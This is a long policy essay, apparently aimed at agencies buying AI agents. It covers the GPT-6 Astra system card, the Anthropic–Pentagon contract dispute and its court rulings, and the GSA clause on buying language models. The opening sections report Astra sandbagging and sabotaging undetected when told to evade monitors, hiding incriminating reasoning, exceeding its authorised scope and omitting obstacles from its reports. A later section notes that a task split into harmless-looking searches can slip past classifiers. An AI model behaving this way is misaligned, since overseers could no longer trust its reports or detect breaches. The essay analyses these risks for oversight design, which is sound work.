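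Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving less favourable outside findings out of its launch announcement, though OpenAI included them in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The announced results and the outside findings can both be right, because a model that has learned to avoid one kind of trap may still fail in a different situation. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A buyer should therefore give more weight to tests that the vendor didn't design and didn't train the model on.

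The system card also warns that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI notes that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol overall. But the monitors OpenAI runs for customers rely partly on written reasoning, so they may miss more if the trend continues.

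### GPT-6.1 Astra and the case for refusal

Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI had cancelled the release after internal testing. According to Bloomberg, the company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its scope and authorisation, or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

OpenAI's tiers would not have solved this problem, because vetting customers doesn't make it safe to give them a model that goes beyond what they have authorised. Tiers work for hacking ability, which OpenAI can give to skilled defenders and withhold from criminals. The faulty reports make the problem worse, because a claims officer who relies on the agent's account of a case can't tell when the agent has gone too far.

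Still, the difference between the two decisions isn't entirely clear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although outside testers had seen it attack targets nobody had given it. OpenAI could argue that Astra kept to its scope better than Sol in the company's own tests. But its stated reason for holding back 6.1 includes no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell how much worse a model has to be before the company refuses to release it. An agency should write down its own threshold before it sees any results, because nobody will be attached to the product yet.

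On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both reach the Critical level, and that OpenAI tightened the default limits so much that the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber work. Both models also omit obstacles they met from their reports more often, a fault similar to one of those that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. OpenAI is investigating the cause. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated.

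Tighter cyber limits don't stop an agent from leaving information out of its report. Suppose the benefits agency's agent can't find a tenancy agreement, assumes the old rent still applies and proposes a payment without mentioning that the agreement is missing. The officer sees nothing unusual in the proposal and approves it. The agency could reduce this risk by having separate software list the documents the agent opened, so that the officer doesn't depend on the agent to mention a missing one.

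A UK AISI test published on 1 December gives a reason to check the barriers too. The institute built a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

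The test conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than the testers intended. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it advised that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date, and that organisations should disconnect any system that doesn't need the internet.

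An agency can reasonably accept a model for limited use if the limits would hold even when the model ignored its instructions, and someone could detect a breach without the model's help. Astra might meet that standard if it drafted letters from a copy of one case file, with no internet access and no connection to the payment system. If it went beyond its task, it could do little more than write a bad letter, and an officer would check that letter against the file.

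The agency should refuse to give the same model a live payments account if the model exceeded its authority in the agency's trials and left that out of its reports. An approval step wouldn't be enough, because the officer would be approving payments based on the same unreliable reports. The agency should also refuse to use the model for letters if its officers don't have time to open the file.

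## Use restrictions in the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI decided which customers could use GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, but a powerful buyer may not accept a seller's limits. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two prohibitions, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but says its contract still protects similar limits. Two courts have since reached opposite rulings on the exclusion, and the ruling that still affects contractors lets the government treat a seller's restriction as a security risk.

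### Anthropic's two prohibitions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, used a version called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy that applied to the department was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that attack people without a human decision.

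Both prohibitions were limits on tasks, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude Gov's monitor gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to track thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

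Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he did not, the department would exclude the company, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March.

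### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a military can't plan around a function that its supplier might withhold. In a court declaration, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described a negotiating meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders stated that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander under attack can't wait for that approval.

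Another argument concerns accountability. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". His reason is that voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but have no such power over Amodei.

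The evidence for a threat in the middle of an operation is weaker. Anthropic showed, without rebuttal from the government, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery. Testing doesn't fully rule that out, since even 300 clean trials can miss a fault that appears once in a hundred cases. But the government also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same worry applies to whichever vendor replaces Anthropic.

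Anthropic's best argument is that a maker may decline uses for which it judges its product unreliable. In *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the California judge summarised the claim as being that Claude "is not ready for safe use" in either of the two prohibited areas. Amodei told the department that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He also offered several times to help the department move to another vendor, which makes the comparison with a veto less apt, because a supplier who helps a customer leave isn't trying to hold up the customer's operations.

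The reliability argument applies better to weapons than to surveillance. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for weapons, given how bad a mistake would be. For surveillance, it warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, which is a reliability problem too. But it also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more accurate model would weaken the case for the weapons prohibition but might strengthen the case for the surveillance prohibition.

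Neither prohibition appears to be based on an evaluation score. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes emails in which Amodei refers to training and testing, but the court mentions no error rate and no result that would have lifted a limit. If Anthropic had offered to drop the weapons prohibition once Claude met an agreed error rate in the department's own trials, the two sides would at least have been arguing about evidence. Instead, the department could only accept or reject Anthropic's judgment.

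### What OpenAI's contract adds to existing law

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also published the contract language it considers relevant, and added to it on 2 March.

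Most of OpenAI's contract terms don't prohibit anything that the law would otherwise allow, so they give the Pentagon's critics nothing new.

| Subject | What the contract provides | Compared with existing law |
|---|---|---|
| General use | "All lawful purposes", subject to applicable law, operational requirements and safety protocols | Restates it; the protocols have no definition |
| Autonomous weapons | The system won't direct them independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Restates it |
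| Other high-stakes decisions | The system won't take over decisions that need human approval under the same rules | Restates it |
| Testing of autonomous systems | Rigorous verification and testing before deployment, citing a Pentagon directive of January 2023 | Restates the directive |
| Private information | Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment and named statutes and orders; no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans | Mostly restates it |
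| Domestic law enforcement | Only what the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws permit | Restates it |
| Domestic surveillance (2 March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially | Probably adds a limit |

The weapons term is much narrower than the red line it is meant to protect. Suppose department policy requires a person to approve every strike on a vehicle but lets a defensive system shoot down incoming drones automatically. OpenAI's red line would bar its model from both jobs, but the contract term would bar it only from the vehicle strikes. Likewise, the term on high-stakes decisions applies only where some other rule already requires a person to approve them.

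The March amendment is more substantial. It prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, and explicitly covers the use of commercially acquired personal data for these purposes. A data broker may sell location records that a government agency would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, so a ban on using them for surveillance could prohibit something the law allows.

The amendment's weakness is its focus on intent. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and its explanatory sentence refers to deliberate tracking. If an analyst investigates a foreign suspect and the model gathers records on 500 Americans along the way, the analyst could say that no one intended it. Anthropic had warned about a similar failure. The amendment also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the department could argue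 that it prohibits only what those laws already prohibit.

OpenAI describes two further limits that go beyond the law. OpenAI says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use the services without a new agreement, but it doesn't quote a contract clause. OpenAI also supplies its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone).

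The contract language contains no evaluation score. The term on testing comes closest to one, but it sets no pass mark and cites a directive that applies to any supplier's AI. A buyer couldn't use that term to work out how well OpenAI's model has to perform before the model may help direct a weapon.

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. When the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies in May 2026, Hegseth's January instruction already required "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. A company that wanted its own limit would therefore have needed an exception to that instruction or wording like OpenAI's, which kept the limit within what the law already required.

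### Whether a change of policy would loosen the limits

OpenAI claims that its contract refers to the weapons and surveillance laws as they stand today, so its limits would survive if the government relaxed those laws. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published wording doesn't limit the term to that meaning.

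They read the contract clause by clause and find that it permits all lawful purposes, and that each apparent restriction applies only for as long as law or policy separately requires it. The contract refers to the 2023 directive by date, but they read this as a description of what the directive requires, not a promise to keep following that version. OpenAI's published language has no "freezing clause", which would state that only the laws in force at signing govern the agreement.

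Howard and Versweyveld support this reading with Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished it. The banks' contracts required them to comply with all applicable statutes, which the Court read as including new ones. In an older case, a railway had given a couple free passes for life in 1871, and the Court refused to enforce the agreement after Congress banned free passes in 1906. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even a clause explicitly freezing the applicable law would bind the federal government.

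The railway case is weaker support than it seems, because the couple lost after Congress made the passes illegal, whereas OpenAI is worried that the law will become more permissive. A buyer can promise not to do something legal without limiting Congress's power, and Anthropic's two prohibitions worked this way for about two years. The Pentagon could therefore probably agree to keep a person in control of weapons whatever the law later allows, but OpenAI's published terms don't contain that promise. OpenAI's best evidence is the date on the directive, but that date appears in a sentence about testing. Holding the Pentagon to the dated version would therefore preserve a duty to test but still allow the rule on human control to change.

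Department policy is easier to change than a statute. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI, whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, points out that the department can rewrite its own policies whenever it wants. The benefits agency's contract could have the same weakness. If it barred the agent from committing payments "where agency policy requires a claims officer", a manager with a backlog could remove the limit by changing the policy, without amending the contract.

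Howard and Versweyveld analyse the original language. Their argument is weaker against the March amendment, which names the forbidden conduct directly. A drafter who wants a limit to last should also name the conduct, and add that the limit applies even if law or policy would permit it.

### What OpenAI could detect

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it can check how the Pentagon uses its models. For this it relies on the cloud-only deployment, classifiers that it runs and updates itself, and staff with security clearances.

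Cloud-only deployment mainly works by preventing some uses. OpenAI doesn't hand over a copy of the model, so the department can't install one in a drone that flies without a network connection. But OpenAI is too confident in concluding that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because those would need to run on local hardware. A model in a data centre could rank targets and pass the list to other software, which could send it to a weapon over a network. OpenAI's servers would process the ranking request but might have no record of whether a person looked at the list before the weapon fired.

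The classifiers could catch a request whose text reveals a breach, such as an instruction to monitor a named American journalist. They would have more trouble with a task that an analyst splits into twenty harmless-looking searches. They also can't account for a legal authority that isn't in the prompt. A search of phone records, for example, may be lawful only with a court order.

When breaches are rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. Suppose the department sends a million requests, ten of which break the rules, and the classifier catches 90% of breaches while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other requests. It would flag nine real breaches and about 1,000 innocent requests. Someone would have to investigate all the flagged requests on a classified system to find the nine breaches.

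The cleared staff could do some of that work. Unlike software, they can ask an analyst what a search was for. But they see only the projects and records the department shows them, and they may not know how an output is used after it leaves OpenAI's system. OpenAI describes engineers deployed with the government and researchers "in the loop", but it doesn't say how many there are, what share of requests they examine, or whether they can stop a request. Without those details, it's hard to tell whether they would review uses before they happen or hear about them months later.

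If OpenAI found a breach, it could terminate the contract. Termination is a severe penalty for a single unlawful search, and a company may hesitate to use it against such a large customer.

OpenAI has more ways to detect a breach than Anthropic did, but most of its published terms prohibit only what is already illegal. Anthropic's prohibitions went further, but it had no way to check whether they were being followed. An agency that wants a vendor to help enforce its limits needs to combine prohibitions like Anthropic's with the kind of access OpenAI has. It would also need its own monitoring, because the vendor can see only its own side of the system.

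### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of them, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to the system | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
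| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, No. 26-1049 |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation in force |

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. As evidence of this motive, she cited the timing and wording of the announcements, which Trump and Hegseth posted on social media the day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth's accused Anthropic of "arrogance". She also cited a four-page memo explaining the designation, in which Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk had increased partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process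 before punishing it.

Officials' behaviour gave her further reason to doubt that they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a step that would have treated Claude as essential to national security. Agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

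Lin held that a company that openly insists on a contract term isn't an adversary who might subvert a system under the statute. The Pentagon also had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but its record contained nothing about what alternatives it had considered. The statute also didn't let Hegseth bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin did accept that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. Lawfare, a legal analysis site, likewise says the government can leave a vendor by ordinary means and doesn't need emergency powers.

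The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

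In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. According to National Law Review's account of the decision, Anthropic manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile intent, but held that § 4713 didn't require any.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so covers only subversive or deceptive acts. A library rule against people who "steal, deface or otherwise remove" books wouldn't normally apply to someone who borrows one. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes, even if the restriction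 is lawful and applied in good faith.

Her warning seems justified, because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse requests for working attacks, and on the majority's reading that training would also be manipulation. National Law Review adds that ordinary commercial features could qualify, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. OpenAI's Pentagon contract is an awkward case because the company has more power over a deployed system than Anthropic had. OpenAI keeps full control of its safety software and can update its classifiers while the department is using the model.

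The majority's reasoning also applies poorly to Anthropic's two prohibitions. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model, its theoretical ability to push updates, and past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. These are reasons to worry that Claude might refuse a task, but the prohibitions were written promises that the Pentagon could have broken without Anthropic knowing.

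The two courts disagreed about the facts as well as the law. Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for speaking out. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, reasoning that it had never retaliated during Anthropic's earlier years of public advocacy. The majority's finding is more worrying for other vendors, because a company can avoid retaliation for speech by keeping quiet but could still be designated for insisting on a limit.

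The majority also let Hegseth make a "clean break" without reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Such a review might have led the Pentagon to accept Claude conditionally, for example by letting it translate documents but excluding it from anything connected to a weapon. The Pentagon may well have had good reasons to avoid the delay and expense. But after this ruling, an agency that designates a vendor under § 4713 may not have to show that it seriously considered accepting the product for only some tasks.

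### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later. They argued that the ruling threatens every defence contractor, because no other court can revisit it (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

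The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That argument is hard to accept because the government's own reading would let it designate suppliers for features that most software has. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by early December.

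National Law Review advises contractors to treat the § 4713 designation as binding until that changes. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's models are "definitely supply chain risks". He said Anthropic's terms bar battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two prohibitions the California court described. If he was describing the same terms, the Pentagon's public case against Anthropic has broadened since the negotiations.

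### Limits from a vendor and limits from an agency

A vendor may still decline a sale or propose a restriction, which binds a government buyer that agrees to it. But since September, a company that insists on a limit the government dislikes risks losing the contract and having other contractors forced to remove its products from their federal work. This will probably hurt smaller companies most. The D.C. Circuit played down the harm to Anthropic by pointing to its reported valuation of more than $900 billion, and few suppliers could make up for lost federal business as easily.

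Neither ruling prevents an agency from restricting its own use of a system. If the benefits agency requires the vendor to block the agent from committing payments, the vendor is delivering what the agency ordered, and it would be strange to call that a supply chain risk. So an agency that agrees with a vendor's limit should make it its own requirement. The vendor should give the agency the test results that support the limit, and the agency can check them in its own trials.

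An agency may also have to reconcile its limits with language such as the Pentagon's "any lawful use", which an early draft of a General Services Administration clause resembled. A right to use a system for any lawful purpose doesn't oblige an agency to use it for all of them. The benefits agency could write:

*The contractor shall configure the agent so that it cannot commit a payment change. This limit applies even if law or agency policy would allow the agent to do so. The agency's chief operating officer may lift it in writing, but only after the agent has passed the payment trials in Annex B.*

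The second sentence addresses the weakness that Howard and Versweyveld found in OpenAI's contract. The third ties the limit to a test result, which neither Anthropic's prohibitions nor OpenAI's published terms do, and lets the agency relax the limit without the vendor's permission.

The drawback is that an agency can waive its own rules. When Anthropic set the limits, it could object as an outsider, and it did. The benefits agency's vendor would have little reason to object if the chief operating officer lifted the limit without running the trials, because the agent would do more work and might earn the vendor more money. The agency should therefore publish the limit and the trial results, and require its inspector general, who isn't responsible for the backlog, to confirm that the agent passed before the limit is lifted.

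## The GSA clause on buying language models

If a US federal agency buys a language model through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that other federal agencies use, the contract may already include some terms on AI in clause 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". GSA issued the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October.

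The clause mostly protects government data. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors can't train models on that data without authorisation and must keep it separate from other customers' data. The clause also gives the government the right to test a model, stop using it and be told about changes to it. The benefits agency could use these rights to support limits on its agent, though it would still have to write the limits.

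### When the clause applies

According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause applies only when a large language model (LLM) is a material feature of the system the government is buying, and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists agentic systems among the products covered. The benefits agency's agent would be covered, because claimants' letters go into the model and draft replies come out.

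The clause does not apply to a contract if the model is incidental to the product, or if the contractor uses it only in internal systems that the government neither receives nor accesses, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The second exception could matter to an agency that outsources its work. A contractor that processed the letters with its own agent and sent back only finished case files might argue that the agent was an internal tool. The officer should settle that question before signing.

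Contracting officers may add the clause to contracts signed before October "with appropriate consideration" (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). This means the vendor has to get something in return. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation and plans formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, so the wording may change again.

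### From any lawful purpose to a narrower licence

GSA's draft of March 2026 would have given vendors much less say over how agencies used their models. It required an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) reports that the draft also barred vendors from refusing to produce an output or perform an analysis because of their own discretionary policies. Together, these terms would have ruled out the kind of prohibition that Anthropic was then defending in its dispute with the Pentagon. The ban on refusals could also have applied to safety measures, such as a model's refusal to write a working cyberattack.

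| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for "AI capabilities", with no definition | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Licence | Any lawful government purpose | Narrower | A licence to use the LLM |
| Foreign AI components | Banned | Preference for American models | Preference for American models, with exceptions for some open ones |
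| Suspension of use | For non-compliance | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Incident notice | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, for any incident affecting a contractor that handles government data | Within 72 hours, if the incident affects the contract's LLM and may affect government data |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

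GSA withdrew the broad licence in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Neither Legal 500 nor MeriTalk lists a ban on refusals among the duties in the final clause. But the clause overrides a vendor's terms of service where they conflict, so a vendor that wants a use restriction to bind the government would do better to negotiate it into the contract than to rely on its standard terms.

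### Testing and stopping a model

According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final clause lets the government run its own automated tests of the model for safety, bias, truthfulness, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". A sabotage evaluation would probably count as a safety test, and the last phrase is broad enough to cover an autonomy evaluation.

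The word "automated" could limit which tests an agency can run. It clearly covers a script that sends the agent 300 letters and scores the results, but it less clearly covers a trial in which claims officers look for planted errors, or one in which an expert spends a week trying to provoke the agent into misbehaving. A vendor might also offer only the bare model for testing, without the case search or the payment system, and a sabotage test of the bare model would be a poor guide to how the complete agent behaves. An agency that wants to test the whole system should get the vendor's agreement in advance.

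The ban on training with government data covers the letters in the agency's trials, because the government submits them. The vendor may not use them to improve the model without permission. If the vendor respects the ban, the agency can reuse its trials after an update with less worry that the new model has learned the answers.

The government also "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". The June draft tied suspension to performance issues, so the agency would have needed to identify a fault. Under the final wording, the agency could suspend the agent after a single worrying run, or while waiting for better evidence. However, suspending the model would also stop the letters, which the agent drafts well. If only the payment changes are a concern, the agency should instead remove the agent's right to commit payments, which it can do in its own account settings without the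 clause.

The clause comes closest to limiting autonomy where it requires "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". This requirement would help the agency get an approval step that holds each payment until an officer acts. But the agency still decides whether to turn that step on, and for which actions.

MeriTalk reports that, for traceability, a system with agentic steps must provide a summary of the steps it records, both in the user interface, if there is one, and in a machine-readable audit trail. The summary need not explain the model's internal reasoning. If the vendor's software writes the summary from the actual tool calls, an officer could see that the agent never opened a tenancy agreement. A summary written by the agent could omit that fact, so the agency should ask which kind it is getting.

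The agency might not own the full logs. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final clause excludes metadata and logs from the "data outputs" that count as government data. An investigator who suspects sabotage would want the complete record and would have to rely on the audit trail or some other right to get it.

### What the vendor must report

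The clause requires contractors to give 30 calendar days' written notice before adding or replacing an LLM. If a third-party provider retires its model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of learning this and make best efforts to provide the successor.

The contractor must also notify the government within seven calendar days of a "material change that materially increases" output bias, decreases safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or worsens the model's performance or truthfulness. The benefits agency would therefore hear about many of the changes it cares about, but often only after they had happened. If its agent handles 10,000 cases a month, it could handle about 2,300 in the seven days before the notice was due.

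Whether a worse sabotage score would trigger this notice depends on what the score measures. If the new model conceals mistakes that the old one reported, the agency could reasonably argue that the model's behavioural constraints or truthfulness had declined. If the new model is only better at hiding a change when testers tell it to, the vendor could reply that the guardrails are the same and the model is more capable. An agency accepting an AI agent for payments would want to know about the worse score in either case. The clause also sets no numerical threshold for "materially", so the vendor makes the first judgment about which changes are large enough to report.

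Incident notice is faster but narrower. The contractor must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects an LLM used in the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The contractor must then send daily updates until it resolves the incident. If a model secretly altered an agency's payment record, that would probably qualify, because it affects the integrity of government data. If the same model broke into a system during the developer's own tests, that probably wouldn't qualify, because the model wasn't working on the contract and no government data was involved. The incidents that led Anthropic to lower its confidence in its safeguards were of this kind.

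The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of having "actual knowledge" of it. A contractor that monitors its agent closely will therefore have more to report than one that doesn't monitor it.

### Subcontractors and the cost of leaving

One company may sell the agent, another host it and a third develop the model. The main contractor is responsible for meeting the clause and must pass the clause's requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI. Nvidia had argued for this approach in its comments, in which its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship".

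The approach suits a clause about data protection but works less well for sabotage. The developer of a model usually knows most about how it behaves in sabotage tests. Suppose the benefits agency's vendor downloads a model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are public, and runs it on the vendor's own servers. The developer never sees claimants' letters, so the vendor has no duty to pass the clause on to the developer. If the developer later finds that the model hides mistakes, it doesn't have to notify the agency, and the vendor can't report the problem if it hasn't heard about it. The vendor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, but a developer that only publishes a model may not count as a subcontractor.

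If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay the cost of decommissioning the system. The clause caps this payment at 25% of the affected task or delivery order. On a $2 million order, the contractor would pay at most $500,000, so if moving to another agent cost $800,000, the agency would have to cover the other $300,000. The agency may not recover even the capped sum after a bad evaluation, because it can terminate for cause only if the contractor breaches the contract, and a high sabotage score is a breach only if the contract makes it one.

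The decommissioning charge originated in a dispute about politics. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency gives a vendor time to fix a problem and then terminates the contract for non-compliance, the order directs the agency to charge the vendor for decommissioning. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-26-04 on how to apply the principles in purchasing.

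### Objections from industry and civil society

The principles drew much of the criticism of GSA's drafts. In August, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to them and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in the June draft, but asked for a clearer scope and a phased start. It also called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. The complaint about these duties has some merit, because a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't control what its users do with government data.

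GSA accepted some of these points. It limited subcontractor duties to firms that handle government data, and exempted fully open models and open-source components from the foreign-control requirements that contractors pass down. The exemption doesn't cover models for which only the weights are published. GSA also replaced the detailed neutrality rules with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, although contractors must still supply documents about the principles on request.

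Civil society groups were relieved but not fully satisfied. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final clause a significant improvement but warned that an official could still use its broad wording to pressure a vendor, as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but objected to putting it in the same sentence as "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that people could interpret very differently.

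Their concern also applies to safety tests. The government can choose what to test for, doesn't have to set a pass mark and can suspend the model whatever the result. An official who dislikes a vendor could commission a safety test, find some failure and stop using the product. A vendor facing such a test would have little reason to help make it harder. The agency can protect both sides by publishing its pass mark in advance and applying it to every vendor that competes for the work.

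### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

The GSA clause mostly sets duties for contractors, while OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets duties for the agencies that use AI. The strictest of these duties apply to "high-impact" uses, the category that the federal hiring memo interprets, which also covers decisions about benefits. An agent that changes payments without review would almost certainly count as high-impact, but one that only drafts replies to requests for forms probably wouldn't.

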